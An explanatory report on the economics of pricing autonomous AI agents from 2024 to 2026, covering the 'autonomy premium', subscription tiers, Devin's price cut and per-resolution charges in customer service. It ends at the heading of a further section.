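# What Buyers Have Paid for Autonomous AI Agents, 2024–2026

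## What a price can reveal, and how autonomy differs from capability

An AI agent is a software product that takes a goal from its user and works towards it over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Chat assistants, an older product, answer one request at a time and leave any action to the user. Between 2024 and 2026, companies began to sell agents at prices and in volumes that chat assistants had not reached. Those sales are evidence of demand, but it is less clear whether buyers are paying for a system that needs less supervision, for the better underlying model that often comes with it, or for both. Telling these apart takes a little economics and a definition of autonomy that does not include skill.

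### Purchases, refusals and surplus

Economists learn what people want in two ways. They can ask, in a survey or a hypothetical choice, which gives a stated preference. Or they can infer a revealed preference from what people buy and do, an approach that Paul Samuelson formalised in 1938. If a buyer could have afforded either of two products and chose one, she preferred it at the prices she faced. This evidence is appealing because she bore the cost of her choice, which a survey respondent does not.

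Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a product, and a single sale rarely shows it. A buyer who subscribes at $30 a month is willing to pay at least $30, though her limit could be $31 or $300, and a buyer who declines is willing to pay at most $30. Only a change in price narrows the range. If a subscriber stays at $30 and cancels at $50, her limit is somewhere between the two, provided that neither the product nor her circumstances changed. The difference between what the product is worth to her and what she pays is her consumer surplus. Revenue figures don't include this surplus or any information about people who declined to buy.

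Revealed preference has known weaknesses, some of them serious here. Researchers seldom see which options a buyer rejected. Tastes also change, so two purchases a year apart may not reflect the same preferences. A first purchase reflects what the buyer expected of the product, and those expectations may be wrong for something as new as an agent, so renewals are better evidence than first sales.

A well-designed experiment can get closer to the most a buyer would pay. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI assistants, asked participants to name the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models. It told them that one model would be picked at random, and that only those whose bid met the cost of providing it would get access, at that cost. Because a bid could not change the price, participants did best by bidding what the service was worth to them. If it was worth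 £8 to someone, bidding £5 would mean missing out at a cost of £6, while bidding £10 could mean paying £9. The study was about personalisation, so its bids do not measure the value of autonomy, but the same procedure could.

### What the user must approve

The word "agent" is little help in sorting products. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research literature, found no standard definition, and compared two company definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, emphasizes a language model that directs its own process and tool use. A seller's product could meet one definition without meeting the other.

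Chat assistants, copilots and agents are better distinguished by what the user must approve. A chat assistant takes no action outside the conversation, so the user has nothing to approve. If it drafts an email, she sends it herself. A copilot suggests or drafts inside another application, such as by completing a line of code in an editor, and the user accepts or rejects each suggestion. An agent takes the steps itself, and the user may approve the risky ones or only the finished result.

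Autonomy here means how many steps a system takes, and how consequential they are, before a person must direct or approve it. Capability means how well the underlying model does a task, however much supervision it gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that capability need not change between levels, it describes how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), would behave at each level.

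A user acting as an operator plans the work while the agent proposes search queries and summarises pages. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan and keeps some of the tasks. As a consultant, she gives feedback on a plan that the agent carries out. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, such as a login screen, or needs her approval for something consequential. As an observer, she can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues place copilots at the lowest level and OpenAI's Operator, a browser-using product sold as an agent, only one level higher, so the label "agent" is a poor guide to a product's autonomy.

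Scales of this kind predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation. It also adopts the five user roles.

A company can pay for a very capable agent and use little of its autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that grades what an agent can do separately from what it may do. Zheng and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature first. An agent's capability limits how much a firm can permit it to do, and the firm decides how much to permit within that limit based on the risk and whether anyone could undo a mistake. For example, a firm can easily reverse a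 coding agent's change to a source-control repository, but not a control command to a chemical plant. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three of the framework's five levels, where people still perform, approve or closely supervise the actions.

Individual users tend to give an agent more autonomy as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, which suggests they were still supervising but had shifted from approving actions in advance to stepping in during the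 work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas an effect of capability alone would more likely have come in jumps. Anthropic acknowledges that the measure is imperfect, because a better model may finish the same job sooner. The data also come from a single vendor's product. Still, the evidence suggests that autonomy in use can rise while the model stays the same.

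Autonomy is only partly independent of capability. Feng and colleagues propose testing agents first with no human help, then with increasing help until they reach a set standard of success. A weak model would need a lot of help to pass. Developers can give such a model as much autonomy as they like, but a buyer may get little from it.

### The autonomy premium

The quantity of interest is the extra amount a buyer would pay for an agent over a supervised product built on the same model. This is the autonomy premium. For each product, start with the value of the finished work, subtract the cost of checking it, and subtract the expected loss from errors that get through:

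*autonomy premium = (value − checking − errors) for the agent, minus (value − checking − errors) for the supervised product*

If a buyer has considered the cost of checking the agent's work and of its errors, her willingness to pay already reflects that cost, and an analyst should not subtract it again. A buyer who has overlooked it will pay more than the agent is worth to her, so the price she pays accurately reflects her willingness to pay but overstates what she gained.

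*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that demand for agents is derived demand, meaning that people want agents for the results they produce. Users may delegate because an agent decides better than they would, or because it decides about as well, perhaps even worse, with far less effort on their part. The paper adds that how these motives turn into willingness to pay "is less clear", partly because buyers will want to know where an agent fails and sellers will find that hard to communicate.

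Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, offer a model in which these costs can be worked through. A worker gains a benefit *b* if a task succeeds and suffers a loss *l* if it fails. With *p* as the probability of success, she picks whatever maximises

*b × p − l × (1 − p) − cost*

She can do the task herself, delegate it without checking the result, or delegate it and check. Checking takes effort, with diminishing returns. If she catches an error, she redoes the task herself at her usual cost.

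In the paper's illustrative example, success brings a benefit of 8 and failure a loss of 6. The AI succeeds 65% of the time without effort from the worker, who succeeds 75% of the time on her own. Suppose the effort of doing the task herself is equivalent to a loss of 2.5. Doing it by hand is then worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5, or 2.0, while delegating without checking is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35, or 3.1. She gains 1.1 by delegating to a system that is worse at the task than she is, because it saves her effort. This is the effort motive. If she also has some skill at checking, and at her best level of effort catches about 58% of the AI's errors, delegation is worth about 4.0 and her gain rises to about 2.0. The same AI is therefore worth nearly twice as much to her as a buyer when she is better at finding its mistakes.

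(The baseline in this calculation is work by hand. For the autonomy premium the baseline is a supervised product, which saves some labour too, so the premium would differ from these gains.)

The model also implies that heavy use does not necessarily mean high willingness to pay. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so she delegates either everything or nothing. With the numbers above, a worker who cannot check at all delegates nothing if her own labour costs 1.3 and everything if it costs 1.5, but in the second case she gains only 0.1. A small improvement in a product could therefore sharply increase use among people who would pay almost nothing for it.

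Employers often pay for agents that their staff use. Huang and colleagues show that a worker can gain from delegating to an agent while her employer ends up worse off, because she saves the effort and the employer bears more of the loss if the agent fails. Staff enthusiasm is therefore a weak guide to what the firm should pay.

If checking matters this much, buyers should pay more for autonomy in work with a quick test of success than in work an expert must read through. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a theoretical basis for this prediction. It contrasts the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power grows, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. It argues that the first widely adopted AI products clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check those in seconds. Longer and weightier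 tasks cannot be checked as quickly. The paper's explanation of early adoption is an interpretation, but the prediction about prices can be tested.

### An invented example

The figures below are made up. They give one buyer's monthly willingness to pay for four products, with checking and errors already taken off.

| | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | $20 | $15 |
| Strong model | $35 | $90 |

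On the weak model, the agent is worth less to the buyer than the chat assistant because it makes so many mistakes that she would rather supervise each answer than clean up afterwards. Her autonomy premium is −$5 on that model and $55 on the strong one, so even one person's premium depends on the model.

The buyer values the strong agent $70 more than the weak chat assistant. Improving the model but keeping the product a chat assistant adds $15 to her valuation, while turning the weak chat assistant into an agent subtracts $5. Those two changes add up to $10. The remaining $60, which statisticians call an interaction, appears only when she gets a strong model and autonomy together.

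Autonomy's share of the $70 depends on which change is counted first. If the model improves first, capability accounts for $15 and autonomy for the following $55, or 79% of the total. If autonomy comes first, it accounts for −$5 and capability for the following $75. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives autonomy $25 and capability $45, but the average is an accounting convention and does not describe any choice the buyer faces. When the interaction is this large, no unique share of agent revenue is due to autonomy, but the question of what this buyer would pay for autonomy, given this model, still has a single answer.

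Real data contain prices and choices but not the values in the table. Suppose the strong chat assistant sells for $25 and the strong agent for $60. The buyer would get a surplus of $10 from the chat assistant and $30 from the agent, so she takes the agent. An observer can conclude that her autonomy premium, which is actually $55, is at least the $35 difference in price. Had she taken the chat assistant, the observer could conclude that the premium was at most $35. These bounds require both products to be on sale with the same model. If the seller offers the strong model only as an agent, and the alternative is the weak chat assistant at $15, an observer who sees her choose the agent can conclude only that she values the combined change in model and autonomy at $45 or more, not how much she values autonomy alone.

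### What else is in the price

Even when both products use the same model, an agent's price usually covers more than autonomy. The plan may include a larger usage allowance, and a customer who keeps hitting the limit on a cheaper plan might upgrade for that alone. The seller may release its newest model to agent customers first. The price may also include integrations with the buyer's email, code or customer records and, for businesses, support and administrative controls. Treating the difference in list prices as an autonomy premium counts all of these as autonomy.

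Integrations are the hardest part of a price to separate out, because an agent without tools can do little. Feng and colleagues distinguish agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, from autonomy. A system that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. A system with many tools that asks before using any of them has a lot of agency but little autonomy. A buyer may be paying for the connection to her customer records and be willing to approve every change.

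A choice experiment can, in principle, price each part of such a bundle. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports one in which each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains its model on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Researchers can use these choices to estimate how much money respondents would give up for each feature. The experiment did not include autonomy. Adding it would be straightforward, but the answers would still be stated preferences about a product that many respondents might never have used.

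### Useful, or merely first in line for investment

The distinction matters because people disagree about why AI companies build agents. The best-known argument that they are responding to demand is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen was replying to the proposal that developers could limit the dangers of AI by building only "tool AIs", which supply information and leave every action to a person.

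Gwern's economic argument for agents begins with the human bottleneck. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, improving the machine can at most double the speed of the process, and removing the person becomes worth more as the machine improves. He also argues that people want outcomes and treat advice as a substitute. A driver, for example, would rather be at her destination than have directions to it. He allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but he still expects the market to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He argues that agents should beat tools even at answering questions, because choosing what to look at, what to compute and what data to gather makes a system better at that too.

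Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do no worse than a tool if it has learned when acting does not help, since it can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. The autonomy premium could never be negative for a product that met this condition. A weak model may not meet it, so the −$5 in the invented example is possible. A setting that lets the user demand approval for every step also allows her to use the agent as a tool. Even a cautious buyer should value an agent with such a setting about as much as the supervised product, since she can turn it into one.

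Eric Drexler disputed this conclusion in 2019, arguing that tools with narrow domains would win economically despite the benefits of agency. But the demand argument is still current. The online essay *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that the laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

A rival, supply-side explanation is that developers decided early that agents were the future, gave them the best models, the most engineering and the most publicity, and sometimes sold them below cost. If so, customers bought agents because they were the better product, and agents would outsell chat assistants even if no buyer valued autonomy.

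Total sales fit both explanations, so other evidence is needed. The cleanest test would offer the same model, with the same allowance and tools, both with and without requests for approval. Buyers will pay extra for the version that does not ask if autonomy is useful, but not if supply explains the sales. A price rise is also informative, because customers attracted by a subsidy should leave when it ends. A third source of evidence is settings that users can change for free. The growth in automatic approval among Claude Code users supports Gwern's view, since nobody charged or paid them to switch it on. The support is modest, because people who reach 750 sessions are disproportionately those who liked the product to begin with.

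Comparing occupations might help, but the present data are lopsided. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled on its public API in early 2026. Programmers can often check code by running it, and autonomy should be worth most when work can be checked this way. They were also the first to build and use agents at scale, so coding agents have had the longest development. Either explanation would predict strong demand from programmers. Evidence that buyers would pay in a field developers had neglected, or were indifferent in one where developers had spent heavily, would better distinguish the two.

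Even the cleanest test, a comparison on one model, can show only that buyers value autonomy in the products that exist, not what they would have paid for supervised products that nobody built. Developers now train models for long tasks with tools, so a "fixed" model is itself partly a product of investment in agents. In the invented example, the strong agent may be worth $90 because developers spent years making it good, and the strong chat assistant might have been worth more than $35 had it received the same attention.

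## What agent products have charged, by subscription tier and by task

The best-known agent companies sell the same agent on several monthly plans, and the more expensive plans mostly allow it to do more work. None of these companies lists one model at two prices, with and without supervision, which would come close to revealing the autonomy premium. Companies that sell agents to businesses have also tried charging by the conversation, the action and the finished job. A charge per finished job is the closest thing to a market price for unsupervised work, but it is common only in customer service.

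### The monthly plans

OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $20 a month for their standard paid plan, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and Anthropic's help page for Claude Pro. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three more expensive plans, the highest at $500. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* prices Max at $100, and Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026) reports that Ultra, the plan above it, costs $200. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* gives prices from June 2026 for the cheapest ChatGPT plans and shows that even the free plan includes some use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

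The table's figures for two products are second-hand. The figures for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, come from a company directory, Komo's *What is Anysphere?*. The figures for Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition, come from *The AI Agent Pricing Map*, a blog survey of 50 companies whose author is building a voice AI product.

| Plan | Monthly price | As of | What the extra money buys over the plan below | Source |
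|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | June 2026 | Allowance | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Oct 2026 | Autonomy, better model, allowance | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | Nov 2026 | Allowance, better chat model, a new agent | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | Nov 2026 | Allowance | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | Nov 2026 | Allowance and speed | OpenAI |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Oct 2026 | Autonomy, better model, allowance | Infobae |
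| Claude Max | $100 | Oct 2026 | Allowance, some access to another model | Infobae |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Oct 2026 | Allowance | Infobae |
| Cursor Pro | $20 | June 2026 | Allowance | Komo |
| Cursor Pro+ | $60 | June 2026 | Allowance | Komo |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 | June 2026 | Allowance | Komo |
| Devin, at launch | $500 | 2024 | (single plan) | *The AI Agent Pricing Map* |
| Devin, entry plan | $20 plus metered use | April 2025 | Any use beyond the minimum | *The AI Agent Pricing Map* |

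Anthropic's first paid tier, at $20, adds Claude Code, a browser agent, the option to hand off or schedule tasks, the Opus model, and a larger usage allowance, according to the company's comparison of its plans. Free users already get web search and file editing. Because the $20 covers both the agent features and the model, it does not measure the value of the agent separately.

Agent features barely change above $20. Anthropic's Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers all have the same ones. Compared with Pro, Max costs five times as much for five times the weekly usage allowance, and Ultra costs ten times as much for ten times the allowance. Part of the extra price of Max also pays for access to Fable, a model that Pro subscribers can use only by buying credits.

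(Ultra used to be called Max 20x, and in late 2025 Anthropic's *How much does the Max plan cost?* promised 20 times Pro's usage for the same $200. A Vietnamese news report, Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, states that the weekly limit of ten times Pro's did not change with the name. The "20x" seems to have described the shorter five-hour allowance.)

OpenAI's subscription tiers gave heavy users a discount. In June 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers ran Codex on largely the same models, though Pro added a fast one in preview. Plus allowed 15 to 80 GPT-5.5 messages every five hours, depending on the size of the task, and the largest Pro plan, at $200, allowed 300 to 1,600. The largest plan therefore offered about 20 times the agent work for ten times the price. Cursor's plans follow the same pattern. Its Pro plan includes at least $20 of model use at the rates developers pay. Cursor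 advertised Ultra as a large "volume of compute at a predictable price", with 20 times the use of Pro. *Clarification on ultra limit*, a reply on the company's forum, puts Ultra's included use at $400 and adds that every plan has every model. A forum reply is weak evidence, but the $400 figure matches the advertised multiple.

In all three sets of subscription tiers, a customer who delegates ten times as much work pays the same or less per unit. The companies appear to be charging for computing. If they expected heavy users to pay extra for independence, they could have reserved their most independent agents for the higher plans, but they mostly have not.

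The allowance is partly tied to autonomy, however. OpenAI counts agent work, in Codex and ChatGPT Work, separately from chat messages to its strongest model. In autumn 2026 it doubled the agent allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500 but left the chat limit unchanged. Using up the largest Codex allowance of June 2026 would have taken at least one message a minute for five hours, or long tasks that use the allowance faster. A person who reads and corrects each step would struggle to use that much. Anyone who pays $200 a month instead of $20 mainly for the extra Codex use, with the same model, values the additional delegated work at $180 a month or more. This lower bound measures the value of more agent work, not how much more an agent is worth than a supervised product.

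OpenAI has also changed what it sells for $200. Digital Trends' *OpenAI wants $500 a month for ChatGPT now* reports that the company launched Pro in late 2024 for researchers and engineers who regularly needed its most demanding models. When OpenAI introduced the Go plan, it still described Pro as "full access to our most powerful model", but by mid-2026 its price list for Pro listed usage first. Anthropic emphasized usage from the start. When it launched Max in April 2025, it told Engadget that it was responding to the popularity of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was strong at coding and which many customers wanted to use without limit (*Anthropic's Max Plan offers nearly unlimited Claude usage for $200 per month*).

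OpenAI's most expensive plan, introduced in September 2026 at $500, adds an "Ultrafast" mode that generates up to 300 tokens a second and uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate. An engineer who leaves an agent running overnight has little reason to pay for that speed, so the plan may appeal more to people who wait for each result.

### Agents that moved down the ladder

Some agents were at first available only on the top plan. OpenAI released Operator, its browser agent, in January 2025 only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Deep research, an agent that reads the web and writes a long report, started on the same plan ten days later. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed limited use of deep research and Codex in the free plan, and agent mode, the successor to Operator, in the $20-a-month Plus plan and above.

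Soha reports that in September 2026 Anthropic moved all the abilities of Cowork, its agent for office tasks, into ordinary Claude conversations for Pro and Max subscribers. In October the company began a trial of Duet, a more proactive assistant that keeps working while the user is away but asks before sending messages, making payments, signing documents or deleting data. Duet costs nothing extra during the trial, but its work counts against the subscriber's allowance.

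We can learn only whether a buyer's autonomy premium is positive or negative from a price gap of zero, not how large it is. The gap may have closed because buyers did not care about autonomy, but competition would also have closed it, since a company cannot charge $180 for a feature that its rival includes in a $20 plan. Sellers also have a reason to include agents at no extra charge. Agents use far more computing than conversations do, so a customer who starts delegating will soon reach her usage limit, and the company can then sell her a larger plan.

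The evidence suggests that access to an agent could not by itself command a high price for long. Operator's exclusivity lasted only months. Once the free plan included a coding agent, price was no longer what kept most people from using one. *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2026 and over 35 million of Work and Codex, about 3% as many. Many of the other ChatGPT users probably had no code to write.

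OpenAI again requires a more expensive plan for its newest agents. *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that at the same September event the company announced "dots", agents that run continuously on computers in the cloud, and gave them to all Pro subscribers. The cheapest way to get one is therefore the $100 plan, which costs $80 more than Plus and also includes a larger allowance and a better chat model. Constantin adds that OpenAI withheld dots from Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If Pro subscriptions grew faster after the launch in countries with dots than in countries without them, the difference would be a fair measure of demand for the agent, provided that the plan was otherwise the same.

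### Devin's price cut

Cognition marketed Devin as the first AI software engineer, a description that could lead buyers to compare its price with an engineer's salary. It put Devin on general sale in December 2024 at $500 a month. In April 2025 it cut the entry price to $20, plus a charge for each "Agent Compute Unit", its measure of the resources Devin uses on a task. *The AI Agent Pricing Map* calls the cut "a market verdict". On this reading, buyers refused to pay $500 because Devin could not reliably deliver the autonomous value that the price implied.

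Buyers may well have refused, since an agent that often fails can be worth less than a supervised product. But the *Map* gives no subscriber numbers, renewal rates or customer interviews to support its conclusion, and a company can cut a price for other reasons.

Devin's $500 and $20 plans did not buy the same thing. The $500 plan was for engineering teams and included a block of usage, while the $20 plan lets a customer start and then pay for what she uses. A heavy user could still run up a $500 bill, and Cognition kept a $500 team plan on sale after April. The 96% drop was in the cost of trying Devin, and the cost of a finished task may have fallen much less. A manager who doubts that an agent works might spend $20 to find out but not $500, even if she would gladly pay $500 for one she knew to be reliable. Her refusal would then reflect uncertainty about the product and be weak evidence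 of how much she values autonomy.

A buyer may also turn down an agent worth more to her than its price because a competing product is a better deal. Programmers could buy Cursor, which has its own agent, for $20 a month, and many did. The annual revenue run rate of Anysphere, its maker, passed $100 million in January 2025 and $500 million by June. Suppose an engineer thought Devin was worth $600 a month and Cursor $300. She would choose Cursor at $20, for a surplus of $280, over Devin at $500, for a surplus of $100. Her choice would show only that she valued Devin at no more than $480 above Cursor, not that she valued it at less than $500.

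Falling costs are the weakest of the explanations. Cognition cut its entry price by 96% in about four months, more than cheaper computing could plausibly account for, and a metered plan passes computing costs on to the customer anyway. The price of a given level of performance does drop quickly in this industry, though. For example, Digital Trends reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Sol approaches the larger GPT-6 Astra in coding at a fifth of the cost.

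The facts fit a narrower claim than the *Map*'s: too few customers would commit $500 in advance to an unproven agent when a familiar alternative cost $20. The price change alone doesn't show whether they would pay that much for autonomy that worked. The most important missing figures are how many of the first subscribers renewed and how much the average customer spent each month after April.

### Agents priced like employees

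Press reports in 2025 said OpenAI planned to charge $2,000 to $20,000 a month for agents, depending on the work. *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Agentic AI Era*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) article by Dharani, Pineda and colleagues (2025), mentions $20,000 as the rumoured price of a "PhD-level research agent" and describes it as modelled on a salary. At that price, the agent would cost $240,000 a year.

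No such product has appeared on OpenAI's public price list. In November 2026 its most expensive plan for individuals, Pro 500, cost a quarter of the lowest rumoured price and a fortieth of the highest. OpenAI negotiates enterprise contracts privately, so it could have sold an agent at one of these prices without announcing it. A business can also spend $20,000 a month on metered agent use, but that bill would depend on how much it used the agents. If the reports were accurate, they are evidence of what OpenAI hoped to charge, but they don't show what anyone would have paid.

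A salary is an awkward basis for pricing software because an employer will pay that much only if the agent replaces a whole employee, and Dharani and colleagues note that complete replacement "remains rare". If someone still has to assign and review the work, the employer should pay at most the salary minus the cost of that person's time and the agent's mistakes. Competition would probably push the price lower. Another copy of an agent costs only the computing to run it, so a rival with a similar model can undercut a price based on wages and still make a profit.

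High prices do not require autonomy either. The *Map* cites an estimate that the legal AI firm Harvey charges $1,000 to $1,200 a month per lawyer, at least twice the price of OpenAI's most expensive plan. Harvey has not confirmed the estimate. Charging per lawyer suggests that the product helps a professional who remains in charge.

### Charges by the conversation, the action and the result

Salesforce, the largest seller of customer-records software, has changed how it charges for its Agentforce agents more than once. According to the *Map*, it launched them in late 2024 at $2 per conversation. Customers complained that they could not tell what counted as one conversation when a job took many steps. In May 2025 Salesforce introduced "Flex Credits" at $0.10 per action, such as updating a record, summarising a case or answering a query. It now offers conversation fees, action charges and per-user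 licences.

Charging per action instead of per conversation made short jobs cheaper. A conversation that takes five actions costs $0.50 under per-action pricing and $2 under per-conversation pricing, and the two prices are equal at 20 actions. Dharani and colleagues describe an unnamed vendor of similar software with a similar history. Its customers objected to paying as much for a short exchange as for a long one, and its sales staff often had to offer substantial discounts to close deals. List prices for agents may therefore overstate what businesses paid.

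Buyers who pay by the conversation or by the action are charged even when the agent fails. At $2 per conversation, with 60% of conversations ending in a solution, each solved query costs the buyer $3.33. Paying by the action may be worse, because an agent that takes more actions to reach the same answer costs more. Sellers of voice agents charge by the minute, also regardless of whether the caller gets what she wanted.

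Outcome-based prices shift this risk to the seller. Intercom, which makes customer service software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves. Zendesk, a competitor, charges $1 to $2 per automated resolution, and in April 2026 HubSpot moved its agents to $0.50 per resolved conversation. Sierra, a start-up that builds service agents for large companies, also charges per successful outcome, but the *Map* gives no figure for it.

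A charge per resolved query comes closer than any subscription to a price for unsupervised work, because the buyer pays only for jobs that her staff did not have to do or approve. Dharani and colleagues describe a customer service vendor that bills only when its agent resolves a query "without human intervention". If the agent passes the customer to a member of staff, the buyer pays nothing for the attempt. She gets no usage allowance and has no direct reason to care which model the agent uses.

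### What sets the price of an outcome

Two numbers limit the price of a resolved query, and one of them is the cost of human labour. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose a query costs the buyer $5 when a member of staff handles it, and that one in ten of the agent's supposed resolutions is false. Each false one costs her $10, since the customer comes back annoyed and somebody has to handle the query after all. The most she should pay per counted resolution is

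*staff cost − share of false resolutions × cost of each = 5 − 0.1 × 10 = $4*

The seller's cost sets the lower limit on price. If each attempt costs $0.30 in computing and the agent resolves 60% of queries, each resolution costs the seller $0.30 ÷ 0.6, or $0.50. Any price between $0.50 and $4 leaves both sides better off. Strong competition pushes the price towards $0.50, so buyers may value an unsupervised resolution at more than the $0.99 that Fin, for example, charges.

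The definition of a resolution affects both the most a buyer would pay and the seller's cost per success. If the contract counts every customer who closes the window without complaint, some of them will have given up, and the buyer pays for failures. If the two sides agree on a definition strict enough to exclude all the false cases, the buyer would pay up to $5, but the agent's success rate would fall from 60% to 54% and the seller's cost would rise to about $0.56 per success. Disputes are likely because every borderline case is worth a dollar or so to one side. Dharani and colleagues report that the customer service vendor's clients disputed whether issues were really resolved, and that the vendor responded with explicit definitions and an arbitration process.

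A bad answer can also do damage that no definition of "resolved" covers. The *Map* cites Klarna, a payments company that claimed AI customer service had saved it $60 million, then moved away from an all-AI model in 2025 after complaints about generic replies.

A buyer who pays per resolution can gain when the agent resolves more conversations, even though the bill rises. The *Map* calculates that a business with 10,000 conversations a month pays Fin $5,940 at a resolution rate of 60% and $7,920 at 80%, so the bill rises by a third when Intercom improves its product. Ada, another seller of service agents, has argued that such pricing "punishes success". But the extra $1,980 pays for 2,000 queries that staff would otherwise have handled at $5 each, or $10,000 in total. A manager gains from this change unless her software budget is fixed and she cannot reduce her staff.

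The autonomy premium is how much more an agent is worth than a copilot on the same model that drafts replies for staff to approve. An outcome price doesn't measure this premium, because it compares the agent with a person working unaided. If drafts cut the cost of handling a query from $5 to $3, the copilot is worth $2 per query. If an agent is worth $4 for each query it resolves, its premium on those queries is $2, half of what an analyst would infer from labour savings alone.

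The evidence also covers a narrow kind of work. A company can check fairly cheaply whether a support query is closed, and it already knows what its staff cost. The same conditions hold in parts of heavy industry. S&P Global's *Pricing the agentic enterprise* (2026) describes Phaidra, whose agents manage cooling in data centres and which charges per megawatt of capacity managed. Its customers pay for responsibility over a physical system, not for a particular result. An outcome price would be hard to agree on where success is slow or expensive to judge, as in legal or strategic work. The focus on customer service fits the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that people adopt AI first where they can check it quickly, but it may also reflect where many vendors concentrated their efforts.

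### How buyers say they would like to pay

Intercom's *Pricing AI agents* reports interviews with people who buy such agents for their companies. None of them wanted to pay by the conversation, and most preferred to pay by the resolution. But they would choose to pay by the conversation if charging by resolution made the same product 20% more expensive, and only a few would accept even a 10% premium. They bought agents mainly to cut support costs. Some also distrusted a proposal to have a second AI confirm that a query was resolved, and one asked how anyone would know that it wasn't "just agreeing with the first".

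Intercom charges per resolution, so it had an interest in the first finding, and it does not disclose how many buyers it interviewed. The price finding is more credible because it is inconvenient for the company, and it also suggests that these buyers treat an agent as cheaper labour. A buyer who chooses mainly on cost per query will switch to the cheapest product, whether or not it is supervised.

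*Which pricing models are the most effective for AI agents*, a 2025 master's thesis from Aalborg University, surveyed 53 business professionals on five ways of paying. The largest group, 23 people (43.4%), preferred a flat-rate subscription. Another 13 (24.5%) preferred outcome-based pricing, and 12 (22.6%) preferred credits, which are bought in advance and spent as the agent works. The one-person gap between second and third place is too small to be meaningful, but the preference for flat rates over usage-based charges was statistically significant. Respondents rated predictable costs as the most important attribute, which is a reasonable explanation for that preference, but the thesis found no significant link between the attributes individuals cared about and the plan they chose.

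The thesis also examined 101 pricing pages for AI agents. Two-thirds of the vendors used credits, 22% charged for usage or overage, 2% offered a flat rate, and fewer than 1% charged by outcome. The thesis interprets this as a mismatch between vendors and their customers. It may equally reflect costs, since a vendor with a flat rate loses money on its heaviest users. The professionals in the survey also did not have to say how much more they would pay to avoid metered pricing. The large consumer plans are a compromise, with a fixed price up to a usage limit and the option to buy credits beyond it.

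Autonomy gives buyers a reason to dislike usage-based pricing. A person using a chat assistant can ask only so many questions in a day, which keeps the bill down. S&P Global reports that business buyers are highly reluctant to sign contracts tied to token use, because an agent working in the background could use a lot of computing on a hard problem before anyone noticed. Buyers have less control over the bill when they supervise an agent less, so they might value unsupervised work highly and still refuse to buy it by the token.

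The alternative is also difficult to define. Dharani and colleagues cite a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 47% of buyers struggled to define a clear, measurable outcome, 36% worried about predicting costs, and 25% found it hard to agree with vendors on how much of a result was due to the software.

Many buyers are also wary of autonomy. In a 2025 survey cited by S&P Global, only 24% of respondents fully supported autonomous behaviour and viewed it as essential. In a BCG survey of IT buyers, 91% were interested only in partially autonomous agents. Dharani and colleagues conclude that vendors who price an agent like an employee may find a limit to what customers will pay. BCG sells advice on pricing, and the article does not give the survey's sample size or the wording of the question. Dharani and colleagues also observe that customers see more value in agents that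 complete a whole task, such as resolving a support query, than in agents that handle one step of a process. These two findings are compatible if "partially autonomous" means that people keep the difficult cases, as when a service agent resolves routine queries and passes the rest to staff.

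## Revenue of coding agents compared with chat assistants

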